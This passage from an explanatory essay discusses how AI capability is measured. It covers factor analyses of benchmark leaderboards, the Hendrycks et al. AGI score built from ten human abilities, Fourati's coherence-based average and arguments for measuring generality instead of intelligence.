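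Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. It had complete scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as its level of reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps. The correlations between benchmarks were all positive and averaged .79, and the first component explained 79 per cent of the variance. The correlations would be close to zero if each benchmark measured a separate and unrelated ability, which *AI Cartography* (2026) describes as a common assumption behind leaderboards.

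These results show little sign that the general factor is breaking up, although the benchmarks differed from Krakauer's. Release date accounted for about half of the variance in the general factor. Controlling for release date lowered the first factor's share of the variance the benchmarks had in common from 75 to 60 per cent, but the margin of error for this change ranged from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

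Zhu also hid each work-related benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the others explained 77 per cent of the variance, and three separate factors explained 81 per cent. The three factors did better only with methods that assume straight-line relationships, and the average did better with methods that do not. A single number therefore explains most of the variation in models' scores, and separate factors may explain a little more.

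Tests of creativity have produced a similar result. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that one factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variance across six areas of creativity in 83 models.

### A score built from ten human abilities

Factor analysis needs many models, but people often want to know how close a single model is to human intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their scoring on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that they started from 16 broad human abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They arranged the rest into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and scored two of OpenAI's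 models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Companies have released much stronger models since, so the totals are out of date. The uneven profile still shows how factor analysis can miss a large gap in ability. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in a sample scored zero, that test would have no variance and could not correlate with anything. A general factor describes how models differ, so a weakness they all share does not affect it.

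*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with drawing on a century of experience in building tests and naming a clear comparison group. It also points out that the definition does not specify whether a model may rely on a person to prompt it.

The total depends on how the abilities are weighted, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same hierarchy of human abilities but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A model that averaged 80 per cent on the mental abilities and had no body would score 40 per cent. Which total is more useful depends on whether someone wants help with mental or physical tasks.

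A list of human abilities also may not suit a machine. Psychologists derived the hierarchy from differences between people, and a language model's abilities may not divide up in the same way. In *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, Serpico and Frixione (2018) gave AI researchers a related warning. They wrote that the statistical *g* is well established but a general mechanism in the brain is not, so engineers who try to copy such a mechanism may be copying something that does not exist.

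### Scoring evenness

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine that is held back by its weakest parts. But their total score adds up separate abilities, so ten extra points for mathematics would make up for being unable to store any long-term memories. They warn that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

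Fares Fourati proposes a different solution in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which is to replace the ordinary average with a family of averages:

score = (average of *s*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Here *s* is the score on each ability, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose one system scores 50 on each of two abilities, and another scores 90 and 10. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50 for both. When *p* is −1, the even system still gets 50, but the uneven one gets only 18. The formula is undefined when *p* is 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which gives the uneven system 30. The final score is the average of the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

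On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. (The first version of the definition gave GPT-5 58 per cent instead of 57.) Fourati notes that GPT-5's lower score is closer to the 10 to 18 per cent it got on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of reasoning puzzles. This is weak support for the measure, because another benchmark could have matched the higher score.

The measure is also very sensitive to how zeros are handled. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Replacing them with 0.1 per cent instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16 to about 31.

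Evenness across abilities is still a reasonable goal for a machine that has to work without help. In process overlap theory, too, strength in one domain cannot make up for weakness in another. The choice of average matters less for most people's IQ scores, because healthy adults rarely have an ability close to zero.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that AI researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's expected performance on a task drawn from the whole range of tasks it might face. In their view, people who measure intelligence usually assume that a fixed set of tasks can reveal it and that a real property lies behind the scores. They think measuring generality requires neither assumption.

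They imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three games, and it copes with them all. The second concentrates on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and cannot find one, because the games make incompatible demands. The example shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in a general trait, but the incompatible demands are assumed from the start, so it cannot show that no such trait exists. Whatever lets the first robot switch between games might be the "athletic intelligence" the third engineer was looking for.

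Anyone measuring generality also has to decide which tasks count and how often each should come up. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence is the same kind of average, with weights that depend on complexity. Generality is therefore another index, though it implies nothing about what causes the scores.

Dhar and colleagues give a second formula, which rates a model as more general when its successes fall within a narrow range of difficulty. Under this formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores eight times as high for generality as one that solves every task up to difficulty 4. So the formula makes sense only alongside a separate measure of the model's ability.

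Their practical complaint is that so-called intelligence benchmarks fail to predict which models people prefer or which do well at everyday tasks. They cite comparisons in which models rank differently on abstract puzzles and in users' ratings. Zhu's results give more support to a general score, since an average of other benchmarks predicted most of the variance in scores on the work-related ones. But the work-related tests were benchmarks too, and success on them may not carry over to an actual job.

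### What carries over to people

A strong general factor can arise among systems that acquired all their abilities through training, as it does among language models. A general factor in people's scores is therefore not, by itself, evidence that their abilities are inborn. It also isn't evidence that their abilities are all learned, because developers fix some of a language model's features before training, as psychologists do with their simpler networks.

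Language models are much weaker evidence than the mutualism simulation that a general factor can arise without a common cause. The simulation ruled one out by giving every capacity an independent limit. Nobody did that for language models, which have obvious candidates for a common cause, such as size and amount of training. Zhu describes a 2026 thesis in which Ryan Kearns adjusted benchmark scores for the improvement that a model's scale would predict. The average correlation fell from .64 to .48, so scale may explain some of the general factor, but a good deal remains. This is closer to Garlick's theory of plasticity than to Thomson's unrelated bonds.

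The size of the general factor in models is not evidence of how large it should be in people. Companies choose which models to release, copy one another's methods and often build several models from the same trained network, so a sample of models should not be treated like a sample of unrelated people. Unlike people, models are also designed to beat their predecessors on the same tests.

Experiments on models could be more informative than further correlations. Ilić and Gignac describe one in which researchers compared versions of Google's PaLM 2 ranging from 3.9 to 16.1 billion parameters. The larger versions did better on 27 benchmarks, though the gains were steadier on some than on others. Researchers could check whether such gains are proportional to each benchmark's loading on the general factor, as they should be if size acts through a single general ability. To test for mutualism,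 they could also train a model on one skill and see which others improve. Children may learn differently, so a positive result would only suggest what to look for in them.
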